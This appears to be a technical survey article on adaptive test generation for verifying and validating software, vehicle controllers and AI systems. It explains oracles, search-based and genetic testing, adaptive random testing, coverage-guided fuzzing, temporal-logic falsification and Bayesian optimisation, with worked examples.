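# Generating new test cases from earlier test results in the verification and validation of AI systems

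## How test results can choose the next test

In adaptive test generation, the results of earlier tests determine the next tests. A tester runs a few tests, sees how close each one came to a failure, uses those results to create new tests, and repeats the process until something fails or the budget (the runs, hours or dollars available) runs out. The more familiar practice is to use a fixed test set, where someone chooses every test before seeing any results. Programmers tried the adaptive approach on ordinary software in the 1970s. Engineers later applied it to vehicle controllers, and since 2022 language models have written test questions for other language models. The program, controller or model being tested is called the system under test.

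Such tests can serve verification or validation. Verification is confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, according to the ISO definition reproduced in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*. Validation is confirmation by the same kind of evidence that the system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, according to the ISO definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's risk framework. A braking controller may meet a written requirement to react within half a second, and so pass verification, but fail validation in a city full of cyclists because nobody wrote a requirement about cyclists. Usage varies somewhat between fields. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "validation" for nearly all testing of full prototypes in simulated surroundings,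 and "formal verification" for mathematical proof that a system is safe.

### A test and its oracle

A test case is one input, scenario or conversation set-up, together with what the tester checks after running it. The oracle is the part of the test that decides whether the outcome is a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, but an oracle can confirm this only if it already has the rule about century years. The oracle problem is that, for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. The problem is worse for machine learning, where many desired properties are hard to state formally and require specialist knowledge (*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*,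 2021).

Testers rely on partial oracles, which catch some wrong outputs but miss others. An assertion states a condition that every output must meet, for example that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. A faulty function that called 1900 a leap year would still pass this check. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs, and differential testing compares two programs that ought to agree. A language model can also serve as a judge model, which reads the output and gives a verdict. Mughal and Bilal warn that the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it, because the judge may be applying a written specification or only what it learned in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed used no specification for their verdicts.

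An oracle can pass a real failure or report a failure where the system behaved correctly, and *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) notes that it can hardly exclude both errors at once. People may also disagree about the right outcome, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) raises this possibility for engineers working on the same program. False alarms cause more trouble in adaptive testing than in a fixed test set, because a search that moves toward apparent failures also moves toward places where the oracle wrongly reports failures, and can use up many of its tests there.

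### One day, 1,200 runs

If one simulated driving scenario takes 72 seconds to run, a day allows 1,200 runs. If one scenario in 1,000 ends in a collision, a day of independent random tests will find 1.2 collisions on average, but the chance of finding none is $0.999^{1200}$, or about 30%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 runs, or two and a half days. If only one scenario in 100,000 ends in a collision, it takes about 300,000 runs, or about 250 days.

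A tester that records only pass or fail treats missing another car by half a metre the same as missing it by fifty. A score records the difference, because it is a number computed from the outcome that measures how promising the test was. Corso and colleagues report that a common score for collision avoidance is the distance at the point of closest approach.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a score can guide a search. A slower car cuts in ahead of the car under test. The tester can vary the gap between the two cars at that moment, $g$ metres, and the difference in their speeds, $v$ metres per second. The first three runs vary one quantity at a time, and all three pass.

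| Run | Gap at cut-in | Speed difference | Predicted closest approach | Measured closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 5 m/s | none | 12.5 m |
| 2 | 15 m | 5 m/s | none | 7.5 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 8 m/s | none | 5.6 m |
| 4 | 15 m | 8 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 5 | 35 m | 15 m/s | 4.5 m | collision |

Next comes the analysis. Between runs 1 and 2 the gap shrank by 5 m and the clearance fell by 5 m. Between runs 1 and 3 the speed difference grew by 3 m/s and the clearance fell by 6.9 m, or 2.3 m for each extra metre per second. The tester can put the two trends together in a surrogate model, a cheap model fitted to earlier results that predicts tests not yet run:

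$$\text{predicted clearance} = 12.5 - (20 - g) - 2.3\,(v - 5)$$

The tester uses this to propose two new cases. Run 4 combines the two changes that reduced the clearance, and the model predicts 0.6 m. Run 5 tests a much slower car cutting in much further ahead, because the earlier runs provide no information about those conditions.

Before running either test, which would take 72 seconds, the tester checks that it is valid, meaning that it could occur in the intended use and has a correct expected outcome. A lorry pulling out of a slip road 54 km/h slower than the traffic passes this check. A car that appears from nowhere two metres ahead at that speed difference would certainly cause a collision, but no driver could avoid it, so the tester would learn nothing useful about the controller. Searches tend towards such cases unless they are constrained, because impossible situations score very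 well.

When the tester runs the new cases, run 4 matches the surrogate model's prediction, but run 5 ends in a collision that the model did not predict. The invented controller waits one second and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $v + v^2/10$ metres to eliminate a speed difference of $v$ m/s. At 15 m/s it needs 37.5 m, but it had only 35 m. The first three runs could not reveal the squared term because their speed differences were low. The tester now refits the model to all five results and uses it to propose new cases.

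When to stop is less obvious. A tester who wants a single failure can stop at run 5. Otherwise, there are always infinitely many tests left to run, so Corso and colleagues describe several other stopping points: when the estimated failure probability is below some threshold with high confidence, when coverage (how much of a space or program the tests have exercised) is sufficient for the space of scenarios, or when more runs hardly raise that coverage. In practice, testers often stop when the budget runs out.

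### Exploration and exploitation

Run 4 is an example of exploitation, which means testing where the results so far look worst, and run 5 is an example of exploration, which means testing where there are no results yet. A tester who only exploited would also have found a collision here, by cutting another metre from the gap in run 4, but would still have believed that 35 m was plenty of room. A tester who only explored would be choosing tests almost at random.

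The balance between broad and local search matters because scores over real scenarios tend to have many local low points, where every small change makes the outcome safer even though there are far worse outcomes elsewhere. Corso and colleagues describe tools that handle this by combining two searches, one that looks for promising regions across the whole space and one that then searches within a region.

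An adaptive search depends on scores that worsen as tests get closer to a failure. If a failure occurs only at one exact setting and every neighbouring run shows a comfortable clearance, the scores can't guide the search. It then does no better than random testing, and may do worse if it keeps returning to a near miss with no failure nearby. An adaptive search also can't run its tests in parallel if it needs each result before proposing the next test, whereas one hundred machines could finish the 1,200 random runs in under fifteen minutes. Testers commonly compromise by proposing tests in batches.

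### What a run can return, and what the tester is after

Pass or fail is the least informative feedback, but once a test has failed, the tester can try similar inputs. With a graded score, the tester can also tell which of two passing tests came closer to failing. A third kind of feedback is coverage of the system's internals, such as which branches of a program an input caused to execute. Measuring it requires access to those internals, which outsiders testing a commercial language model generally lack. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, lists coverage and crashes among the signals that security testers use to refine inputs, along with compilation results when a language model writes the tests. Wienczkowski judges that feedback-guided generation substantially outperforms random exploration for finding vulnerabilities.

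The most informative kind of feedback is an explanation of the failure. If the explanation is that the controller assumes a distant car is moving at traffic speed, testers can try stationary cars, tractors and queues, none of which a numerical search over $g$ and $v$ could reach. The new tests also check the explanation, which may be wrong. It would be wrong for the invented controller above, which simply brakes too late.

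Which feedback is useful depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso and colleagues define three aims. Here $x$ is everything the surroundings do during a scenario, $f(x)$ is the resulting course of events, and $\psi$ is the safety property "no collision". Falsification means searching for any $x$ such that $f(x)$ violates $\psi$. Most-likely failure analysis means searching for the violating $x$ with the highest probability $p(x)$, where $p$ comes from experts or real traffic data. Failure probability estimation means estimating the probability that an $x$ drawn according to $p$ leads to a violation.

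Two other aims are common. A developer who plans to fix the system may want to find many different failures, ideally one from each failure mode (a group of failures that share a cause or a describable condition). Someone writing operating limits may want to find the boundary between pass and fail, which is the curve $g = v + v^2/10$ in the cut-in example.

Each aim needs its own score. Clearance alone is enough for falsification. To find the most likely collision, the score must also reward scenarios that occur often in real use. For variety, it can reward distance from the failures already found. To locate the boundary between passing and failing, it should favor runs with clearance just above or below zero. One collision in five runs does not mean that the car crashes in 20% of cut-ins, because the tester chose those runs for looking dangerous or unfamiliar. Estimating the failure rate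 in ordinary driving requires correcting for that choice.

### Choosing from a list of existing tests

Some methods use results to pick the next test without ever creating one. Computerised adaptive testing, long in use for nursing and medical licensing examinations, is the clearest case. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied it to 38 language models and a confidential bank of 2,815 medical questions, whose properties more than 40,000 medical students had already established by answering them. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$ and a discrimination $\alpha_j$, which says how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. A model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

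$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j(\theta - \beta_j)}}$$

The procedure starts with a random question, updates its estimate of $\theta$ after each answer, and selects the unused question that carries the most information at that estimate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same rule and explains why it works. The information in a question peaks, at $\alpha_j^2/4$, when its difficulty equals the ability of the model under test. Stronger models therefore get harder questions. Zheng and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error of the estimate had fallen to 0.3. That took roughly 37 of the bank's 2,815 questions (1.3%), and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

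This saves a lot of testing, but it can at best reproduce the score that the full bank would have given. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, defines the field's goal as reproducing that score. If no question in the bank tests for a weakness, no method of selecting questions will reveal it. The same limit applies to shortening a safety benchmark to one informative subset for every model, as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also does, and to reordering existing software tests so that those most likely to fail run first.

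Generation can produce cases that are not in the bank, but each new case raises the oracle problem again because it doesn't come with an answer key, as a bank question does. The cut-in search is generation, even though it could be described as selecting from a list of all possible pairs of $g$ and $v$. Nobody had written those cases down or established what should happen in them, which is why the validity check exists.

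Selecting existing tests and generating new ones share some drawbacks. Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive evaluation gives different models different sequences of tests, which makes results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. They recommend keeping a complete log of each sequence, which seems at least as important when the tests themselves are new.

### Why learning systems invite this approach

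Learning systems seldom have the kind of complete specification that lets a tester quickly write sensible cases for a sorting program. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing that NIST still listed as a draft outline in August 2026, states that some requirements cannot become testable criteria and that formal verification of large models is generally infeasible. When testers lack a specification, the system's own behaviour is one of their few guides to what to test next. This makes adaptive testing attractive, but the missing specification also weakens the oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, and so makes the test verdicts harder to defend.

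Another reason is that evaluators cannot test every situation. NIST describes a combinatorial explosion of situations that an evaluator might want to examine, with only a limited number of tests available. If another driver can choose among ten manoeuvres at each of twenty moments, the scenario has $10^{20}$ versions, and 1,200 runs a day would cover only a tiny fraction of them. Failures in a mature system may also be extremely rare, because developers have already removed the easy-to-find ones. Both facts make random testing less likely to find failures, and the same is true of a fixed test set whose designer guessed wrong about where the failures are.

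Fixed test sets still have a clear advantage for measuring accuracy. NIST wants accuracy measured on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and a set of cases chosen because they are dangerous is deliberately unrepresentative.

Finally, NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because a system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. Retraining can fix the exact cases that failed last month but cause new failures at a slightly different speed or wording. The system would then pass a fixed test set built from last month's failures. An adaptive tester can use the old failures as seeds, or starting cases for deriving new ones, and search again for failures near each one.

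## Feedback in software testing and the first vehicle-control tests, 1976 to 2013

Programmers in the 1970s wanted every part of a program to run at least once during testing, because a test cannot expose a fault in code that it never executes. But programs contain branches, where a condition such as "is the balance below zero?" determines which instructions run next, and random inputs almost never satisfy some of these conditions. One known remedy, symbolic execution, works through the program with algebraic symbols in place of numbers and then solves for an input that reaches the branch. *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data* (Miller and Spooner, 1976) proposed numerical maximisation instead for programs that compute with floating-point numbers (a computer's approximation of decimals), and suggested that it might save a lot of time and storage. The tester chooses a path through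 the program and combines the conditions along it into one number that rises as they come closer to holding. An ordinary optimisation routine then adjusts the input to raise that number. The paper's two examples were a matrix factorisation routine and a sorting method.

### Branch distance

Bogdan Korel's *Automated Software Test Data Generation* (1990) treated finding an input that follows a desired path through a program as a minimisation problem. His method runs the real program and finds the first point where it leaves the path. It then computes what testers now call the branch distance, which measures how far the condition at that point was from sending the program the right way. For the condition "$a$ equals $b$" the distance is $|a - b|$, which must reach zero, and for "$a$ is less than $b$" it is $a - b$, which must fall below zero. The search changes one input at a time, starting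 with a small step. If the distance falls, it continues in the same direction with longer steps.

Suppose a program takes a whole number $x$ from 0 to 999,999 and contains a branch that it executes only if $3x = 12{,}000$. Random testing needs a million runs on average to reach that branch. A search can instead use the distance between $3x$ and 12,000 to choose each new input. If it starts at $x = 5{,}000$, the distance is 3,000. At 5,001 the distance rises to 3,003, and at 4,999 it falls to 2,997, so the search continues downward, doubling its step each time: 4,997, 4,993, 4,985 and so on. After nine of these steps it is at 3,977, where the distance is 69. The next step goes too far and increases the distance, so the search returns to 3,977 and starts again with steps of one. It reaches 4,000 on its 23rd run.

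A trivial change to the program defeats this search, even though the program behaves exactly as before. If the programmer first stores whether $3x$ equals 12,000 as yes or no, and the branch then checks the stored value, every wrong $x$ produces the same distance, so the tester has to guess again.

Korel's kind of search can also get stuck at a local minimum. Later researchers tried methods that keep many candidate inputs at once. In *Genetic Algorithms for Dynamic Test Data Generation*, Michael, McGraw and colleagues found that random generation performed worse as programs became more complicated, while a genetic algorithm did considerably better.

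### Breeding fault scenarios for vehicle controllers

Genetic algorithms are programs that imitate biological evolution to solve problems (Mitchell, *Genetic Algorithms*, 1995). In testing, each individual in the population is a test case. The algorithm runs all the test cases, scores each one, and makes the next generation by combining and slightly altering those that scored well.

Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993), in *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, used this method to test software controllers for simulated autonomous vehicles. Their test cases were fault scenarios, which are combinations of things that go wrong during a run. They looked for a minimal set of faults that would degrade the vehicle's performance and a maximal set that it could tolerate without significant loss. A designer can use the minimal set to decide what to repair and the maximal set to judge the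 controller's margin.

*Combining Genetic Algorithms and Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios* (Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2013) describes how Schultz's group encoded scenarios in later work on two simulators, one of an autonomous aircraft and one of a submersible. Each simulator had its own language for describing faults, and the group wrote encodings to match. It also used its knowledge of the vehicles to modify the usual breeding operations. In an invented example, one parent scenario has a compass that reads 10° off and a thruster at half power, and the other has a depth sensor that freezes after a minute. Crossover could give a child the compass fault and the depth fault, and mutation could then change the 10° to 14°. A search for a minimal set of faults needs a score that favours a large loss of performance from few faults, while a search for a maximal set needs one that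 favours many faults with little loss.

Neither result is a proof. The "minimal" set is only the smallest damaging set the search found, because a genetic algorithm doesn't establish that no smaller one exists. Similarly, a controller that tolerates five faults together might still fail with only four of them, if the fifth happened to cancel out another.

Mills and colleagues give every step of a genetic search in their own study, which tested a simulated cloud-computing service rather than a vehicle. They wanted settings under which many customers would give up without obtaining the machines they had requested. The simulator had 129 adjustable parameters with about six values each, or roughly $10^{100}$ combinations. The search went as follows:

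1. The algorithm encoded each combination as a string of 334 bits and began with 200 random strings.
2. It ran a simulation for each string and scored it by the share of customers who gave up.
3. It copied the 16 highest-scoring strings unchanged into the next generation.
4. To fill the other places, it drew parents from the old generation, favouring high scorers, and swapped sections between pairs of parents at three random points.
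5. It flipped each bit of the offspring with a small probability, between 0.1% and 1%, which it raised when the population's scores became too similar.
6. After every 200 generations it replaced everything except the top 16 with new random strings, to get the search exploring again.

Random scenarios scored about 0.2 on average. The average rose to 0.79 within 11 generations and then settled at around 0.65, and by the seventh generation the service was turning away 82% of customers in one scenario. Mills and colleagues then compared the settings in scenarios scoring above 0.70 with those in scenarios scoring below 0.15. The largest difference was in a setting that switched off the clean-up of "orphan" machines, which the service had allocated and lost track of. The researchers knew about this weakness and had expected the search to find it. The next largest difference, which was new to them,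 was in the timeout for customers' requests. A timeout of only 30 seconds made the loss of machines worse. When they repeated the search with the clean-up always on, the short timeout showed the largest difference, and the service still turned away 82% of customers in the worst scenarios.

These results show that the search concentrated on bad scenarios, but they don't show that random testing would have missed the same weaknesses. To show that, Mills and colleagues would have needed to run a similar number of random scenarios (the first search used 100,000) and analyse them in the same way. The first random generation was still useful, because it repeatedly crashed a simulator that had run reliably for several years. Its odd combinations of settings reached code that nobody had exercised. The searches were also slow, and four of them took 74 days on a computing cluster.

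In 1994 the US Navy's aircraft test centre at Patuxent River had less success with genetic search. In *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, Davies, McMaster and Stark tried to generate difficult flight tests for systems such as the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that advised a fighter pilot in combat. Their test cases were flight paths for a hostile interceptor, encoded as thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at successive moments. At first they scored a path by distance alone, and the algorithm quickly converged on unrealistic paths, some below ground. They improved the score by adding limits on the aircraft's speed and a reward for a good final angle of approach.

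In a further experiment, the most dangerous position was inside a 60-degree cone around the target at a range of less than two miles. The search settled in local minima and did not find the cone in the time available. Davies and colleagues concluded that the search effort had gone into establishing that the interceptor must approach the target at all, when the useful question was how it should approach. They compared the problem to finding a needle in a haystack, because the search has little to guide it until it is very close to the answer. They advised testers to reject impossible cases before running them and to save snapshots of the population during the search, since a small local weakness may matter to a tester even if the search later moves on to a worse one.

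Engineers kept the basic design of the 1993 study. In *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Betts and Petty (2016) used a genetic algorithm and a surrogate model to search over starting conditions and sequences of faults for a simulated drone. In 2026, developers of autonomous vehicles were still using genetic algorithms to choose the scenario and the injected faults together.

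### Adaptive random testing

Testers can learn from passed tests even when the tests give no score. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a passing test is weak evidence that nearby inputs will pass too. Chen, Leung and Mak based a method on this in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2004). Before each run, the tester generates several random candidates, commonly ten, and measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run. The tester then runs the candidate with the greatest distance. On the small numerical programs in their study, the method needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure.

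Chen and Merkel, in *An Upper Bound on Software Testing Effectiveness* (2008), showed that little further improvement was possible. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of inputs that fail. Random testing then needs $1/\theta$ tests on average to find the first failure. Suppose the tester knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing region but has no idea where it lies. Each passing test can rule out at most a fraction $\theta$ of the region's possible positions, so after $n$ tests the chance of still having found nothing is at least $1 - n\theta$. Adding up these chances gives the smallest possible expected number of tests:

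$$E \;\ge\; \sum_{n=0}^{1/\theta} (1 - n\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

If one input in 1,000 causes a failure, random testing takes 1,000 runs on average to find a failure, and no strategy can average much below 500 without information about where the failing inputs are.

Korel's branch-distance search needed 23 runs to find one value among a million, where this bound would suggest about 500,000. The bound applies to tests that return only pass or fail, whereas each run of Korel's search also returned a distance that showed which direction to search next.

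Arcuri and Briand objected that even the factor of two usually could not be achieved. *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011) reports their experiments on 3,727 deliberately altered programs with nearly ten trillion test cases. They objected partly to the method's computing time. With ten candidates per run, it calculates about $5n^2$ distances to choose $n$ tests. If one input in a million fails, even the best case of 500,000 tests requires more than a trillion distance calculations, and in that time a fast program could run far more than a million random tests. On a textbook program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, random testing found failures in milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

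Arcuri and Briand also criticised the evidence for adaptive random testing, which came from simulations or from programs with unrealistically high failure rates. When failures are common, a tester needs few runs and calculates few distances, so the method's computing time is hardly noticeable. They also compared it with random testing using the same small number of tests for each, which avoids most of that computing time, and adaptive random testing was still only slightly more likely to find a failure.

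Supporters of the method have responded with faster versions that compare a candidate with only some of the earlier tests, or only with those in the same part of the input space. They also argue that the time spent choosing a test matters less when the test itself is slow. This second argument is convincing for vehicle simulators, because choosing 1,200 driving scenarios takes about 7 million distance calculations, which is negligible beside the day needed to simulate them. Rare failures would still take weeks to find, though. If one scenario in 100,000 ends in a collision, random testing takes 83 days on average to find one, and spreading out the tests would at best reduce this to about 42.

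### Building on inputs that worked

Feedback can be useful without measuring how close a test came to failing. *Feedback-Directed Random Test Generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) describes Randoop, a tool that uses such feedback to test software libraries. A test for a library is a sequence of calls, such as creating a calendar date, changing its month and adding it to a list. Randoop builds longer sequences from shorter ones it has already run. It picks a call at random, takes the values the call needs from earlier sequences, and runs the new sequence immediately.

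If a sequence of calls breaks a general rule, such as the rule that every object must equal itself, Randoop reports a probable fault. If the sequence runs normally and produces something new, Randoop saves it for reuse. It doesn't extend a sequence that throws an error or only recreates an object it already has. A purely random generator may set a month to −1 and then add twenty more useless calls, whereas Randoop drops the sequence at once. On 14 large libraries totalling 780,000 lines of code, Randoop found faults that neither undirected random generation nor model checking (a systematic search through a program's possible states) had found.

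American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to try to crash it. AFL uses coverage as its feedback. It keeps a queue of input files, beginning with one or more seeds. It takes a file from the queue, mutates it by flipping bits, changing numbers or splicing in part of another file, and runs the program on the result. Instructions that AFL has inserted into the program record which jumps the run made from one block of code to another, and roughly how often. If the mutated file causes a new jump, or a markedly different number of repetitions, AFL adds it to the queue as a starting point for later mutations. AFL saves files that cause crashes separately for a person to examine, and discards the rest.

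In 2014 Zalewski used AFL to test a program that reads JPEG images, with a text file containing the word "hello" as the only seed. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid, though blank, image without being given a description of the JPEG format. The program checks a file piece by piece, so each piece that AFL got right made the program run new code. AFL kept the files that did this, and the small gains accumulated into a valid image.

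This only works if the program checks in small steps. Suppose a file must begin with four particular bytes. If the program compares one byte at a time and branches after each, the fuzzer can find all four in at most 1,024 tries, 256 for each byte. If the program compares all four at once, a file with three correct bytes executes the same code as a file with none, and the fuzzer must guess among about 4.3 billion possibilities. AFL++, a successor to AFL, can split such comparisons into single bytes before testing starts, which restores the feedback.

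Numerical conditions cause similar trouble, and for them branch distance provides information that coverage lacks. Fu and Su (2017) built CoverMe, which reaches new branches by repeatedly minimising a function derived from the program. On Sun's library of mathematical functions in C, it covered 90.8% of branches on average in 6.9 seconds, far more than random testing, AFL or Austin, an earlier tool for floating-point code. The comparison favours CoverMe because Fu and Su designed it for this kind of numerical code, and a fuzzer would have more of an advantage on file formats. The figure measures branches reached, and a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault.

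That last limitation is severe for a vehicle controller. The invented controller that brakes too late in a cut-in executes the same braking instructions whether the other car is 5 or 15 metres per second slower. After a fuzzer had run a test in which the controller braked safely, the run that ends in a collision would reach no new code, so the fuzzer would not keep it. A neural network similarly does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so researchers who built fuzzers for such networks from 2017 had to define coverage differently.

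## Searching for violations of a formal requirement, from 2009

Korel's branch distance measured how far one condition in a program was from holding. Researchers testing vehicle and aircraft controllers extended the idea to requirements about a whole run, such as "the car always stays more than 2 metres behind the car in front". The tester writes the requirement in a formal language, computes how far each simulated run was from violating it, and searches for inputs that make this number negative. This is the usual falsification method for such systems. It needs a simulator but not the controller's code, so it also works on systems too large for a mathematical proof.

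### Turning a requirement into a score

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how something changes over time. One of them, signal temporal logic, starts from inequalities about measured quantities. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which apply over a stated window of time. If $d(t)$ is the distance in metres to the car in front, the requirement for a five-second run is

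$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,\big(d(t) > 2\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means "always". Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), and Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), gave rules for computing a number from such a formula and a recorded run. Testers call this number the robustness. For the distance requirement it is the smallest margin at any time during the run:

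$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 5} \big(d(t) - 2\big)$$

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Distance minus 2 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The smallest margin in this invented run is 0.6 m, at four seconds, so $\rho = 0.6$ and the run satisfies the requirement. If the distance at that moment were 1.7 m, $\rho$ would be −0.3 and the run would violate the requirement, even though the cars never touch. A value of exactly zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

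The other operators follow similar rules. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its time window. A tester can therefore score quite complicated requirements. One benchmark requires that, at every moment of the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between two cars begins within the next 30 seconds. Its score is found by taking the minimum over each five-second stretch, then the maximum of those results over each 30-second window, and then the minimum of those maximums over the first 65 seconds.

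These minimums and maximums can leave the search without useful information. In the run above, only the distance at four seconds affects the score, so bringing the cars closer at two seconds makes no difference unless the distance falls below 2.6 m. Requirements that combine quantities on different scales cause another difficulty. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of an annual competition between falsification tools, includes this requirement for an automatic gearbox: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four. To violate it, a test must keep the engine slow while making the car go fast. The score is the larger of two numbers, the engine's peak minus 3,000 and 35 minus the car's peak speed. A run that peaks at 3,500 revolutions and a speed of 34 scores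 500, while a run that peaks at 3,400 and a speed of 10 scores 400. The second run therefore counts as closer to a violation, although its speed is much further from the limit.

ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, computes a number for one part of the requirement at a time and checks only whether the other parts are true or false, so it avoids comparing the two scales. It uses a tree search to choose which part to compute a number for.

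### S-TaLiRo, Breach and their optimisers

Donzé released Breach in 2010, and Annpureddy, Liu and colleagues released S-TaLiRo in 2011. Both are Matlab toolboxes that can test models in Simulink, where many engineers draw a controller and the machine it controls as connected blocks. The user supplies the model, the formula and the permitted range of each input. The toolbox runs a simulation, computes the robustness and passes it to an optimiser, which proposes the next input.

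*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that testers commonly use optimisers that need no derivatives, because the robustness generally has kinks and many local minima. S-TaLiRo's best-known optimiser is simulated annealing, which changes the current input at random and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the robustness, to escape a local minimum, but does so less often as the search goes on. S-TaLiRo's developers also tried ant-colony search, which samples more often near inputs that gave low robustness.

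Breach offers the Nelder–Mead method, which moves a small cluster of points towards lower robustness, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. Yancosek and Baheri (2024) describe CMA-ES in *BEACON*. It draws a group of test inputs from a normal distribution, runs them, and keeps those with the lowest robustness. It then centres the distribution on their average, reshapes it to match their spread, and draws the next group. If the worst cut-ins combine short gaps with large speed differences, the distribution stretches in that direction, and later tests vary both quantities together.

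Many inputs are signals that change during the run, such as the position of the accelerator pedal. Testers usually set the signal's value at a few moments, called control points, and fill in the rest by a simple rule. Each control point adds a dimension to the search. In the competition's car-chasing model, a throttle and a brake with 20 segments each give 40 numbers to choose.

*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) showed that evenly spaced control points can make this problem needlessly worse. In its toy example, a violation requires the input to jump from a low value to a high one between 0.51 and 0.55 seconds. It takes at least nine evenly spaced control points to place one inside that window, but a single point with an adjustable time is enough. The paper's method starts with constant signals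 and adds adjustable points one by one. Each new point adds two unknowns, its time and its value, so the method still has to find violations before the signals become complicated.

### One round of Bayesian optimisation

A driving simulator that includes pedestrians, other cars and road conditions typically runs at about real-time speed, so each run takes at least several seconds. Spending some computing time on choosing each test carefully can therefore be worthwhile. Bayesian optimisation chooses tests using a surrogate model called a Gaussian process. For any test not yet run, the model predicts a score and gives a standard deviation, which is small near earlier tests and large far from them.

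The controller from the cut-in example waits one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². Suppose the gap always starts at 35 m and the tester varies only the speed difference $v$, up to 14 m/s. The requirement is again to keep the gap above 2 m. Tests at 5 m/s and 10 m/s have already given robustness values of 25.5 and 13.0.

**Fit.** The tester starts from a guess that every test will score 20, with a standard deviation of 10. A kernel states how strongly the scores of two tests go together, and here it falls off with the difference in speed:

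$$k(v, v') = 100\, e^{-(v - v')^2/32}$$

The predicted score $m$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ for a new test are then

$$m(v) = 20 + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - 20), \qquad \sigma^2(v) = 100 - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ contains the two results, $\mathbf{K}$ contains the kernel values for the tests already run (100 for each test with itself and 45.8 for the two tests with each other), and $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel values between the new test and each earlier one. For a new test at 14 m/s, $\mathbf{k}$ is (8.0, 60.7).

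**Choose.** An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number that says how useful a test would be. Yancosek and Baheri use the lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. With a multiple of two, three possible tests compare as follows:

| Speed difference | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound |
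|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 20.6 | 2.6 | 15.4 |
| 11 m/s | 11.9 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 m/s | 13.6 | 7.6 | −1.6 |

The test at 11 m/s has the lowest prediction, but the tester is already fairly sure of its result. The test at 14 m/s has the lowest bound, so it runs next.

At 14 m/s the car comes within 1.4 m, so the robustness is −0.6 and the tester has found a violation. To look for more violations, the tester refits the model with this third result. Its prediction for 12 m/s falls from 11.8 to 4.5, and the standard deviation falls from 4.2 to 1.5. The true value is 6.6.

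Other acquisition functions make the trade-off differently. Silvetti and colleagues pick candidates at random in proportion to their estimated probability of violation. That probability is about 4% for the test at 14 m/s and practically zero for the other two. Entropy search selects the test that should most reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest score lies.

The method depends on the kernel's assumption that similar tests have similar scores. A requirement with several parts fits this assumption less well, because the score has a kink wherever a different part becomes the worst one. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, therefore fitted a separate Gaussian process to each part and combined the predictions. The score also doesn't measure how severe a collision is. With a 35 m gap, every speed difference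 above about 14.4 m/s ends in a collision, where the distance is zero and the robustness is −2. A tester who wants to find the worst crash has to add impact speed to the score.

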